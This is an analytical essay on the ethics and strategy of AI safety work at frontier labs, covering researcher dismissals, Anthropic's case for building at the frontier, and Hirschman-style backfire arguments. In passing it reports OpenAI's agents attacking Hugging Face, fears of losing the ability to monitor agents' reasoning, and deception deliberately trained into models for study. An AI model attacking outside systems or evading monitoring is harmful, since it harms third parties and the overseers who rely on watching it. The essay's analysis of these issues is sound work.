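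He credits Anthropic with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next big training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. These facts weaken his case, because each decision could have lost Anthropic its lead. That he volunteers them makes his testimony easier to trust.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Korbak, only verbally and without details, that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. Korbak believes he was dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said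 OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property.

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. OpenAI's research leaders replied that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They said an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI called individual employment matters private and did not want a public exchange.

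In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, suspects that OpenAI's reasons for the firings were pretexts, because it gave each researcher a different one in simultaneous meetings. But he also mentions a *Wall Street Journal* report suggesting that the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation. The fired researchers have an obvious grievance, and OpenAI has the records but won't release them. We can't tell who is right from what both sides have published. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and whether it gives them real access will be better evidence of its attitude than its account of the firings.

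Wang thought that the remaining staff would conclude they could be next. If they did, their silence is now even weaker evidence that they approve. It was never good evidence, because people who stay may have shares, friends or a visa to lose. Some have spoken up, though. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 frontier-lab employees, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. A critic who hears only from the leavers has a biased sample, because many of the people who stayed know at least as much, and some, like Hubinger, have examined the danger closely and think they can do more good where they are.

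### Whether to join, stay or leave

Christiano chose to return to OpenAI in September 2026, when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% over three years. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable, but that OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it rose to the occasion. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge the company by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

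Ngo was sad and disappointed. He wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with low integrity. He thought AI companies had captured much of AI safety, and that the field could not recover without discussing them honestly. He took Christiano's new position as a commitment not to have that discussion, and resigned his membership of Constellation, a research community where he considered Christiano's influence especially strong.

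Christiano's figures are worrying, so he has not stopped talking about the danger in general. But Ngo was worried about candour towards the companies, and on that he has a point, because a director has to be careful about what he says in public. One participant in the discussion defended a division of labour in which some people enter powerful institutions and give up some of their freedom to speak publicly, while others stay independent. That could work, provided the independent ones can find out what happens inside. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, so Christiano has a power that no dissenting employee has. But if he loses an argument there, the public may never hear of it unless he resigns and explains why.

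That month forum writers also argued about what employees should do. One proposed that they refuse harmful work and make the company fire them. Colleagues who saw a thoughtful person fired over a moral objection would trust management less, so managers might prefer to negotiate. Others replied that a rich company would just give her harmless work and wait for a better excuse to fire her. They also thought resignation was easier to verify, because everyone can see that a person has left, whereas someone who stays to resist can persuade herself that she is resisting when she isn't.

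An early OpenAI employee said he had joined determined not to work on capabilities and had succeeded in avoiding it, though he thought his experience was unusual. Refusing harmful work is harder when people disagree about which work that is. Someone who turns down a capabilities project may take a safety project that improves the product and speeds up its release.

Those who favoured quitting pointed to Coxon. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public attention to AI risk surged after his post, but that calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies contributed. His resignation also prompted Hubinger and Marks to speak more bluntly than employees usually do, which suggests that resigning can encourage those who remain to speak out. But a newspaper had an article ready when he posted, and few people who resign will get nearly as large an audience.

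Kokotajlo's exit had a smaller result that is easier to trace. He refused to sign one agreement, journalists published its terms, and within days OpenAI stopped using them. Wiblin gives a similar example that required nobody to resign. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have made it very hard for the government to halt dangerous AI training and overridden many state AI laws. After people criticised it online, the company said it would rewrite the part about state laws. In both cases, critics had a text to point to and the company could change it quickly. Coxon was asking two companies to leave a race, which is much harder to get from either.

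## Hearing the case for building at the frontier

People at the companies Coxon criticised can answer that the race would be more dangerous if they left it. If they are right, a cautious person should help to build advanced AI, and a critic has no contradiction to expose. Anthropic has called its position "a calculated bet" and denied that it is "cognitive dissonance", in a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted mockingly.

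Amodei gave the fullest version of this defence in November 2026. He thinks the risk from AI depends on how people build it, so he helped start Anthropic. The theory was that a careful company could make other developers' models safer as well as its own, and so leave the world at less risk than if the company did not exist.

This is a claim about consequences, so the fact that Amodei both fears AI and builds it doesn't refute the claim. A critic has to examine the reasons for it, some of which are much better than others.

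### If careful people stayed out

The best-known reason for building at the frontier is that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so careful people should be among the leaders. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, calls the technology's progress "inexorable" and adds, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it."

The blogger Scott Alexander used a similar argument in 2022 to explain why the AI safety movement did not treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those most susceptible to shame. He thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where people took the movement's arguments seriously. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook. Alexander asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040,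 Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

He admitted that he had made up the dates. If the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, he thought, thirty more years of alignment research might change the answer. But he also expected the movement to lose its allies if it became hostile. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and AI researchers who might have moved into safety would start to see the movement as a threat to their way of life. One defender of the labs, replying to Ellen, argued that if people who worry about AI refuse to do capabilities work, people who worry less will do it, and progress will slow only a little.

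Alexander's argument would fail if the leaders' closest competitors were equally careful, or so far behind that the leaders could wait without being overtaken. There is some evidence that they are far behind, since Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. If so, the two could slow down together for a while without handing the lead to anyone careless. But these two labs, both founded in the name of safety, are racing each other, whereas Alexander liked the idea of a single careful team with a clear lead and time to spare.

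Amodei also has reasons to keep building that don't depend on careless rivals. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what others do. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone joined it. If he would not, he should defend building AI on its merits rather than rely on the claim that others will build it anyway.

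Nobody knows how feasible an agreement would have been. In one forum exchange, one person guessed that Anthropic would have had about a 10% chance of coordinating meaningfully with OpenAI and Google if it had really tried, and another guessed 1–2%. The first suggested hiring a full-time team of negotiators, which seems cheap for a company of Anthropic's size even if the chance is nearer 2%.

A more serious problem is that anyone who thinks they would be more careful than the current leaders can use the argument to justify starting a new lab. Alexander noted that OpenAI could hardly claim to be avoiding a race, since its creation had probably started one. Suppose ten honest groups are thinking of starting a lab, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would be more careful than the leaders. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about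 89%. Founders should therefore want better evidence than their own confidence that they would be more careful.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei says that he and Anthropic's other founders left OpenAI because they did not feel that its leaders took seriously how hard it is to build AI well. They had worked there, so they knew more about their rival than most founders do. He describes the years since as almost a "side-by-side experiment" in doing things differently. But the two companies compete, and OpenAI might have hurried less without Anthropic as a rival, so we can't learn from comparing their records whether founding Anthropic made the world safer.

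### Whether safety research needs frontier models

In 2023 Anthropic gave several reasons why safety researchers need the most capable models. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on them. Anthropic added that ordinary customer access is not enough, because researchers have to look inside the models and retrain them.

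In *The Checklist*, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman sets out what his company would have to do to make AI safe. An early item is "Not Missing the Boat on Capabilities". He thinks Anthropic's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, which would make a failed training run a setback for safety too.

If this argument is right, there should be important safety results that nobody could have got from smaller models. The evidence in Anthropic's own account is mixed. By 2023, its interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, had already succeeded with small language models and found a mechanism that seemed to explain much of the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Anthropic also planned to study deception by training it into models too small to be dangerous. People outside a frontier lab could have done at least some of this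 work.

Amodei has since made the argument harder to defend for those early years. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But if researchers could learn so little from those models, the need to study them was a poor reason to build them.

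A defender can reply that Anthropic had to be at the frontier in 2023 to be there in 2026, when Amodei considers the models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. That seems plausible because catching up has become so expensive. But on this account, the years of competition were mainly preparation for later research. Amodei now wants to slow down to gain an extra year or two for that research, and critics can argue that the competition is partly why he is short of time.

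A recent arrangement may show whether careful people need to own a lab. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving employee-like access in October to a team from METR, which evaluates frontier models but doesn't build them. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. If this works, some researchers will be able to study the strongest models from the inside without starting a company to make them, though they will still need a lab willing to let them in. Mowshowitz thinks the labs' evaluators are not getting everything that "employee-like access" promised, because the labs have intellectual property to protect.

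Anthropic also said that if AI safety proved essentially unsolvable, it would gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This matters to the defence because it gives the company a condition for abandoning its bet. But Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he expects to find out in time.

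### The race to the top

Amodei hopes that AI companies will compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He gives recruitment as an example. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, people who want to work for a responsible company choose it over its rivals. Amodei asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

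Mowshowitz likes this but worries that people may name the practice to fit in at Anthropic, giving other companies a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. Amodei might not mind, as long as the other companies improve. Still, his stories about recruits are weak evidence of why a practice spread. Looking at what rivals adopted and what it committed them to is more informative.

| Practice at Anthropic | Who else adopted it | What it required |
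|---|---|---|
| Delaying the first Claude (2022) | No known case of copying | Giving up about six months of possible sales |
| Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) | OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, Meta and xAI in early 2025 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, with limits on release or development that varied by company |
| Risk reports | OpenAI, and Google on some occasions | Mostly the company's own assessment of its models |
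| Embedded evaluators (September 2026) | OpenAI promised to match it | Employee-like access for outsiders, with no common standard for what they may see |

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that after Anthropic published its scaling policy, the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. This is true of OpenAI and arguably of Google DeepMind, the two that Blockchain News' *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3 AI Safety* mentions in its account of Anthropic's review. Meta and xAI took well over a year. Some of the credit also belongs to people who did not build frontier models. METR, under an earlier name, was urging companies to adopt such policies in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks.

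The copied policies had some substance. The first version of OpenAI's policy ruled out releasing a model if the risk was still "high" after safeguards, and ruled out developing it further if the risk was still "critical". Google DeepMind defined warning levels but was less definite about what it would do when a model reached them. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and the following year Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause. Companies that follow a leader in adopting stricter commitments may also follow it in weakening them, and GovAI is concerned that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to do so.

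In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair defence against the accusation of bad faith. But it also means the original policy could last only if the race to the top succeeded, so rewriting it suggests Anthropic did not expect its rivals to follow far enough.

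The idea of embedded evaluators spread faster. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman responded to Amodei's September essay by promising the same access at OpenAI. Six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, then signed a White House accord on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At Anthropic, METR can publish its findings without the company's approval, apart from narrow categories such as customer data, and can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need the company's permission to publish. A rival could therefore copy the lowest level and claim to have outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet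 set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Rivals could hardly have followed Anthropic's example when it delayed the first Claude, because they didn't know about the decision until Anthropic described it in March 2023, months after ChatGPT came out. The delay would otherwise be the best example of caution, because Amodei thinks Anthropic lost the chance to have ChatGPT's success by waiting. He says the company was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race.

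Safety practices do spread between labs, and Anthropic deserves some of the credit. Mowshowitz's main objection is that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic pushes other labs both to improve their safety practices and to build superintelligence sooner. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Amodei accepts part of this. He says the race to the top works to some extent from behind and better if Anthropic leads, but that leading "also accelerates the field". That gives Anthropic a reason to stay slightly behind, where it would have less influence but accelerate the field less. To justify leading, Amodei would have to show that the extra influence is worth the extra speed. He offers the company's track record, which doesn't separate Anthropic's influence on safety from its effect on the field's speed.

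### Whether governments listen

People who build frontier models can tell governments about dangers they have seen, and officials may listen to a large company more readily than to a worried academic. We could confirm this if a government granted a lab's request after refusing the same request from outsiders.

Amodei's September essay was a reasonable test. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, in the New Indian Express, reports that the heads of three rival companies endorsed it within 48 hours, but Donald Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the proposal an attempt to hold China back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei had also asked America to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips,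 so Beijing had an obvious reason to be suspicious.

Governments were more receptive to smaller requests that don't slow anyone down. The White House accord supported outside evaluation, and America and China took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and governments might have taken both measures in response to the attack alone.

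In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic is winning this competition, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Economists have long suspected that regulated industries shape the rules to suit themselves. Alexander considered this possibility in 2022 and was willing to accept it. He thought that rules allowing only three big companies to research AGI, very slowly, would satisfy both the movement and the companies, and he would set aside his libertarian objections if necessary.

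A lab's commercial success may get it a meeting with officials, but it also gives them a reason to distrust what the lab says. A lab with access can also use it to ask for weaker rules, as Anthropic did with SB 1047.

### Investing in AI to pay for safety

A successful lab can spend some of its revenue on safety work that nobody else would fund. Amodei's best example is interpretability, where he says Anthropic supported a team for about four years when the work had no commercial value, and published the results so that others could use them. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI from inside companies. But Anthropic has to keep selling competitive models to continue paying for such work.

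Tallinn, who is often asked why he invests in AI if he is worried about it, defends investing on similar grounds. Besides his claim that founders can easily raise money without him, he gave two reasons. The first is that the more he is worth, the more he gives away. The second is that safety work needs his money most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best, so his investments work somewhat like insurance.

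Unlike ordinary insurance, Tallinn's investment may have made the harm he was insuring against more likely. A lot depends on whether Anthropic's founders could have done without him. Tallinn said that they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. He also thought it plausible, though unclear, that pointing to investors who shared their concerns had helped them recruit. If so, he gave them something an ordinary venture capitalist could not have given, even if they could have raised the same amount elsewhere. He could also have insured himself by buying Google shares from another shareholder in 2021. He would then have stood to gain from rapid progress in AI without giving a new competitor any money.

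Tallinn conceded more than most defenders of the labs do. He called the criticism fair from the standpoint of functional decision theory, on which you should choose as if you were deciding for everyone who reasons as you do. One investor who stays out may change nothing, but if all investors like him stayed out, a lab might lose the backers it most wanted. Wei Dai, whose refusal to invest had prompted this concession, replied that he doubted people's decisions are linked closely enough for the theory to apply, so he had not relied on it. He had refused because he wanted to avoid bias and did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk.

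Tallinn had also worried about signalling approval, and had discussed it with Yudkowsky before investing. The defence of his choice depends on whether the profits reach safety work in time, and whether that work outweighs any harm from the companies he backed. Asked about limits on his giving, he mentioned cryptocurrency prices and the difficulty of turning his assets into cash. On whether the safety work had made up for the harm, he said only that the uncertainty "sucks". He did not think a world in which he had turned Anthropic down was obviously better, but he allowed that the difference might still become apparent.

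## Judging a claim that safety efforts backfired

Tallinn doesn't know whether investing in Anthropic made the world safer, but some critics are sure that the AI safety movement made it more dangerous. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman studied this kind of accusation, that people who tried to reduce a risk increased it instead. He found that opponents of reform had been making it for two hundred years, and he thought it was true much less often than they claimed.

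### Hirschman's three theses

In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture based on the book's first chapter, Hirschman explained why opponents of a reform seldom attack its aim. If the public wants to help the poor, an opponent of poor relief does better to say he shares that aim and argue that relief won't achieve it.

The perversity thesis is the claim that a reform will produce the opposite of what the reformers intend. Critics of the English Poor Laws said that relief encouraged idleness and so created more poverty. In 1833, one essayist called the laws "the arch-creator of distress". The next year, Parliament restricted relief to workhouses, which were meant to deter people from asking for it. The workhouses were so cruel that they discredited the argument for decades, but critics of American welfare programmes revived it in the twentieth century.

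The futility thesis is that a reform will change nothing important. Shorten (2015), in *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, gives the example of Gaetano Mosca, Vilfredo Pareto and Roberto Michels, who held that a few people would go on ruling the many, even under a government that looked democratic.

According to the jeopardy thesis, a reform might work but would endanger something valuable that society has already achieved. Friedrich Hayek, for example, argued that collectivism threatened individual liberty, and opponents of the welfare state took up his argument.

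Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but he thought this was uncommon because the exact opposite of the intended effect is only one of many possible unintended consequences. Some side effects are welcome, and some reforms have hardly any. Disability benefits, for example, don't lead people to blind themselves. More often, a side effect cancels part of the gain. Seatbelts may make some drivers careless enough to cause accidents, but they are unlikely to increase deaths overall.

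Hirschman had also investigated a case himself, a 1936 Colombian land reform meant to turn tenants into owners. According to most local accounts, it had instead led landowners to evict their tenants. When Hirschman went through the historical record, he found that the law had done much of what it was meant to do. He suspected that people like finding perverse effects because it makes them feel cleverer than the reformers.

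His most general reason was that governments usually make policy in small, repeated steps, so they can notice a backfire and correct it. This applies less to AI labs, because founding a lab is one large step that the founders can't easily undo once they have investors and competitors. They may not find out for years whether they raised or lowered the risk. A backfire therefore seems more likely with AI labs than with welfare policy, though that doesn't establish whether one happened.

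While writing the book, Hirschman noticed that reformers had matching bad habits, and he added a chapter about them. Reformers claim that disaster will follow unless we act at once, that history is on their side, or that their reform will strengthen every earlier one. Defenders of the frontier labs make all three arguments. They warn that careless people will build advanced AI if careful people don't, call the technology's progress "inexorable", and say that commercial success and safety research support each other.

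In an essay for The American Prospect, Hirschman advised reformers to give up the first two arguments because they appeal to fear rather than judgement. He was less critical of the third, since reforms sometimes do help each other, but he wanted reformers themselves to look for the conflicts. He thought that people who are convinced their reform faces no obstacles can easily come to feel that nothing should be allowed to obstruct it.

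Hirschman also warned against looking too hard for perverse effects. When American reformers proposed taking child support directly from absent fathers' wages, somebody circulated a long list of ways it could go wrong. Fathers might press for abortions, work off the books, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman thought these possibilities were worth considering, but that being able to imagine them is little evidence of how often they will happen. The same caution applies to the idea that an ambitious engineer might read a warning about superintelligence and decide to build one.

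An argument can have a familiar form and still be true. A reviewer in Chronicles, a conservative magazine, pointed out that disaster sometimes follows when leaders refuse to reform, and gave the example of Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to redistribute land in mainland China and ended up in exile on Taiwan. On the other side, Edmund Burke opposed the French Revolution and predicted in 1790 that it would end in "an ignoble oligarchy". The Terror and Napoleon's dictatorship followed.

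In *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, Dunn (1991) agrees that Burke was right in the short term but thinks Hirschman put him under the wrong thesis. Dunn reads Burke as mainly arguing that rebuilding the whole state would destroy rights people already had, which is a jeopardy argument. If even Hirschman's first example is hard to classify, we shouldn't expect to settle an argument by naming its type. Hirschman's history is a good reason to ask for evidence when someone claims that safety efforts backfired, but it isn't evidence against the claim.

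### Sorting the claims about AI safety

The best-known claim that safety efforts backfired is that the movement's warnings attracted people to building AGI. Someone who warns that a technology could destroy humanity also implies that it would be extraordinarily powerful, and some listeners will be more interested in the power than the danger. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) quotes a tweet from that February in which Altman said that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with getting "many of us" interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

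In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Émile Torres argues that no group has done more to accelerate the race to AGI than the people who say it may kill everyone. Torres says they popularised the idea of AGI, held the conferences where early researchers met, and founded, funded or joined the companies in the race. Torres thinks one could plausibly argue that without them "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all".

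henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, makes a similar claim from inside effective altruism, citing its members' work on RLHF and on scaling up language models. He admits that all this might have happened anyway. Like Ngo, he wants the movement to achieve its aim, so we can't dismiss his argument as a polite way of opposing that aim, as Hirschman suspected of many people who used the perversity thesis.

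The futility claim is that the labs would have been founded even without the safety movement. In Hirschman's examples, critics of a reform argue that it is futile, but in AI safety, mostly the movement's defenders use the argument. They say that AI was going to matter eventually, and that in a market economy several companies were likely to compete to build it. They add that billionaires who backed a lab out of fear might have needed a different pitch, but somebody would have made one. A critic can use the same argument to conclude that the movement's efforts to make the labs careful achieved nothing, because competition determines how the labs behave.

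Ngo's worry that AI companies have captured much of AI safety is closer to jeopardy. He could accept that working with the labs reduced some risks and still think that the field lost its candour as a result, on which much of its usefulness depends. This claim is harder to assess than a simple backfire, because it involves comparing a gain in safety with a loss of a different kind.

The charges of perversity (that an effort backfired) and futility (that it changed nothing) can't both be wholly true of the same effort. If an equally dangerous race would have started just as soon without the warnings, they did no harm. So a critic can't blame the movement for starting the race and also dismiss it as irrelevant beside commercial pressure. A defender also can't easily say that the movement greatly influenced how safe the labs are but had no effect on how fast they move.

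According to Shorten, Hirschman expected people to use both the futility and perversity theses in the same debate, arguing first that a reform does nothing and then, once it clearly has effects, that it backfires. Shorten thinks this makes people sound too calculating, since they can sincerely hold inconsistent views without noticing.

Both theses can be partly true. If the warnings started the race three years earlier than it would have started otherwise, the defender would be right that the labs were coming anyway, but people who wanted more time to prepare would still have lost three years.

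### What a backfire claim must prove

To show that a safety effort backfired, a critic needs to trace a causal path from the effort to the danger and establish what would have happened without it. The critic also needs to show that the effort did more harm than good. The claim about warnings is strongest on the causal path.

*How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's early AI investments and one of DeepMind's founders, and how he helped connect the company with Thiel. Salon puts Thiel's first investment at $1.85 million.

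The path to OpenAI depends more on Altman's word. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeats his remark about Yudkowsky without adding evidence. Altman knows why he helped start OpenAI, but he was writing more than seven years later, and Torres thinks he was partly trolling Yudkowsky, who had been blaming people like him for humanity's likely doom. His writing from 2015 is better evidence because he had no such reason to tease anyone then. His blog posts show that he had absorbed the warnings before OpenAI existed, and his email to Musk shows that he also wanted someone to build advanced AI before Google did.

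That email suggests a different path from the one Torres emphasises. If Altman believed the warnings and concluded that better people than Google should build AGI, the warnings not only advertised a prize but also gave him an altruistic reason to compete for it. People who fear that they are advertising a dangerous technology can keep quiet about it, but if their listeners are drawing the wrong conclusion, they have to argue against that conclusion.

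The physicist Leo Szilard, henryaj recalls, withheld his findings when he realised that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, and urged his colleagues not to spread the idea. He changed course when he came to believe that Germany was working on a bomb, and pressed the American government to build one first. henryaj thinks the AI safety movement went straight to building and should perhaps have tried secrecy first, since it isn't obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions on training language models. But the movement could not have recruited safety researchers or alerted governments to the danger without telling them about it.

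The critic also has to check that the influence came from safety efforts. Salon reports that Yudkowsky started a mailing list in 2001 whose topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to improve itself very rapidly. Legg wrote on that list. Hagey also writes that Yudkowsky wanted to speed up the Singularity before he came to fear it. If Legg got some of his interest in AGI from Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm, then that enthusiasm had its intended effect, which is different from a warning backfiring. Torres counts both kinds of influence against the doomers.

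The counterfactual is much harder to establish. Torres writes that without Yudkowsky's Singularity Summit, DeepMind might not have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did". The introduction to Thiel hardly mattered if Hassabis would have found another investor three months later. It may have mattered a lot if nobody else would have backed such an unfashionable idea in 2010, especially as Altman and Musk started OpenAI to rival DeepMind. But Google also had its own AI researchers, who went on to invent the transformer.

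Torres's comparison between doomers and accelerationists doesn't show whether the doomers sped up AGI by much. The doomers could have done more than anybody else to speed it up and still have brought it only a month nearer, if nobody else had much effect either.

Even if the critic can show that the warnings sped up AI development, she still has to compare that harm with the good they did. The same warnings brought people into alignment research. Torres says that Yudkowsky's blog posts persuaded Tallinn that AGI could be an existential risk, and Tallinn went on to fund both frontier labs and a great deal of safety work. Torres counts the contributions to the race but doesn't weigh the safety work against them. The movement could still have done more harm than good, but to show that, the critic has to estimate its overall effect on risk, and speed is only one of the things that affect risk.

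### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. Suppose a safety researcher is thinking of joining a frontier lab. Her work there would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. But it would also make the lab's models more useful and bring powerful AI six months sooner. Each month of lost preparation adds 0.4 points to the risk, so the speed-up would add 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 points. Joining the lab would therefore increase the risk by 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 points overall.

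But if she turned the job down, somebody else might cause the same speed-up. If there is a 50% chance of that, the expected harm from her joining falls to 1.2 points, and taking the job looks good. Somebody else might also do the same safety work. If there is a 50% chance of that too, the expected benefit falls to 1 point, and taking the job looks bad again.

| What others would have done anyway | Risk she removes | Risk she adds | Net change in risk |
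|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 higher |
| 50% chance of causing the speed-up | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 lower |
| 50% chance of causing the speed-up, 50% chance of doing the safety work | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 higher |

More generally, let *p* be the chance that others would have caused the speed-up and *q* the chance that they would have done the safety work. Taking the job then reduces the risk by 2(1 − *q*) − 2.4(1 − *p*) points. If *p* and *q* are equal, this comes to −0.4(1 − *p*), which is never positive. So if the harm and the good were equally likely to happen anyway, taking that into account can make the net harm smaller but can't turn it into a benefit. To show a net benefit, she has to show that the harm was more likely than the good to happen without her. If *p* is 50%, for example, *q* has to be below 40%.

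She may well be able to show this. Companies will pay many people to make models more capable, and fewer people may be willing or able to do her safety work. But if the lab has several equally good candidates for her job, *q* could be higher than *p*. She also has a motive to get this wrong, because she probably wants the job, and it is pleasant to believe that someone else would do the harm if she didn't, but not the good.

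The answer also depends heavily on how much risk each lost month adds. If a month added 0.3 points instead of 0.4, the speed-up would add only 1.8 points, and joining would look good even if nobody else would have done anything. Nobody can measure the risk from AI precisely enough to tell 0.3 from 0.4. The calculation is more useful when the added risk and the safety gain are very different in size. If her work brought powerful AI only a week nearer, it would add about 0.1 points of risk, and she would not need precise figures to see that 2 points of safety outweighed that.

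The calculation can also give a different result for the movement than for her. Suppose only other safety researchers might have caused the speed-up in her place, and nobody else would have done her safety work. Given what the others are likely to do, she is right to count 1.2 points of harm and take the job. But a critic who accuses the whole movement has to ask what would have happened if every safety researcher had stayed out. Nobody would then have caused the speed-up, so the movement is responsible for the full 2.4 points of harm against 2 points of good.

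## Tracing whether alignment research sped up AI

Ngo argues that safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sped up AI. In *What just happened?*, he traces particular research projects to particular products. This makes his version of the backfire claim easier to check than Torres's, which is mostly about who inspired, introduced and funded whom.

His word for producing the opposite of one's stated goals is "pessimization", and whether it fits depends on what we compare the outcome with. One reader of his post took it to mean leaving things worse than if you had done nothing, and thought safety researchers had done well by that test, because AI systems of any given ability are better aligned than they would have been without them. Another reader agreed, but preferred to compare them with researchers who had stayed out of the labs and refused to work on capabilities. Doing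 less good than they could have is a milder accusation than doing harm. Effective altruists would probably have done more for farm animals if none of them had gone to work on AI, but nobody says that they harmed the animals.

Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and at OpenAI from 2021. He says money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He saw some of this himself, but he was not at OpenAI when its researchers developed RLHF and built GPT-2 and GPT-3. For those years he relies on published writing, two journalists' books and what people have told him. He also wants readers to leave mainstream alignment work for the more scientific kind he now favours, which gives him some reason to portray the mainstream unfavourably.

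Ngo doesn't claim to know that the speed-up was bad for the world. When readers pressed him on the size of the harm, he said his main complaint was how much people had rationalised. One reader replied that many safety researchers had openly treated a speed-up as a harm worth accepting. To prove that these researchers were fooling themselves, Ngo would need to show either that the harm was too great to accept or that their arguments were too poor to be sincere.

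### From RLHF to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) himself describes many of the steps in the first causal chain. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, most researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train AI on. He considered having a program supply the feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people would make a more compelling demonstration. Training on human feedback worked surprisingly well. Geoffrey Irving, who also joined in 2017, then led a larger team that had RLHF working on language models by 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano's team refined the method until it seemed ready to use in products. Some of the team then applied it, eventually under Ryan Lowe, and that work became InstructGPT.

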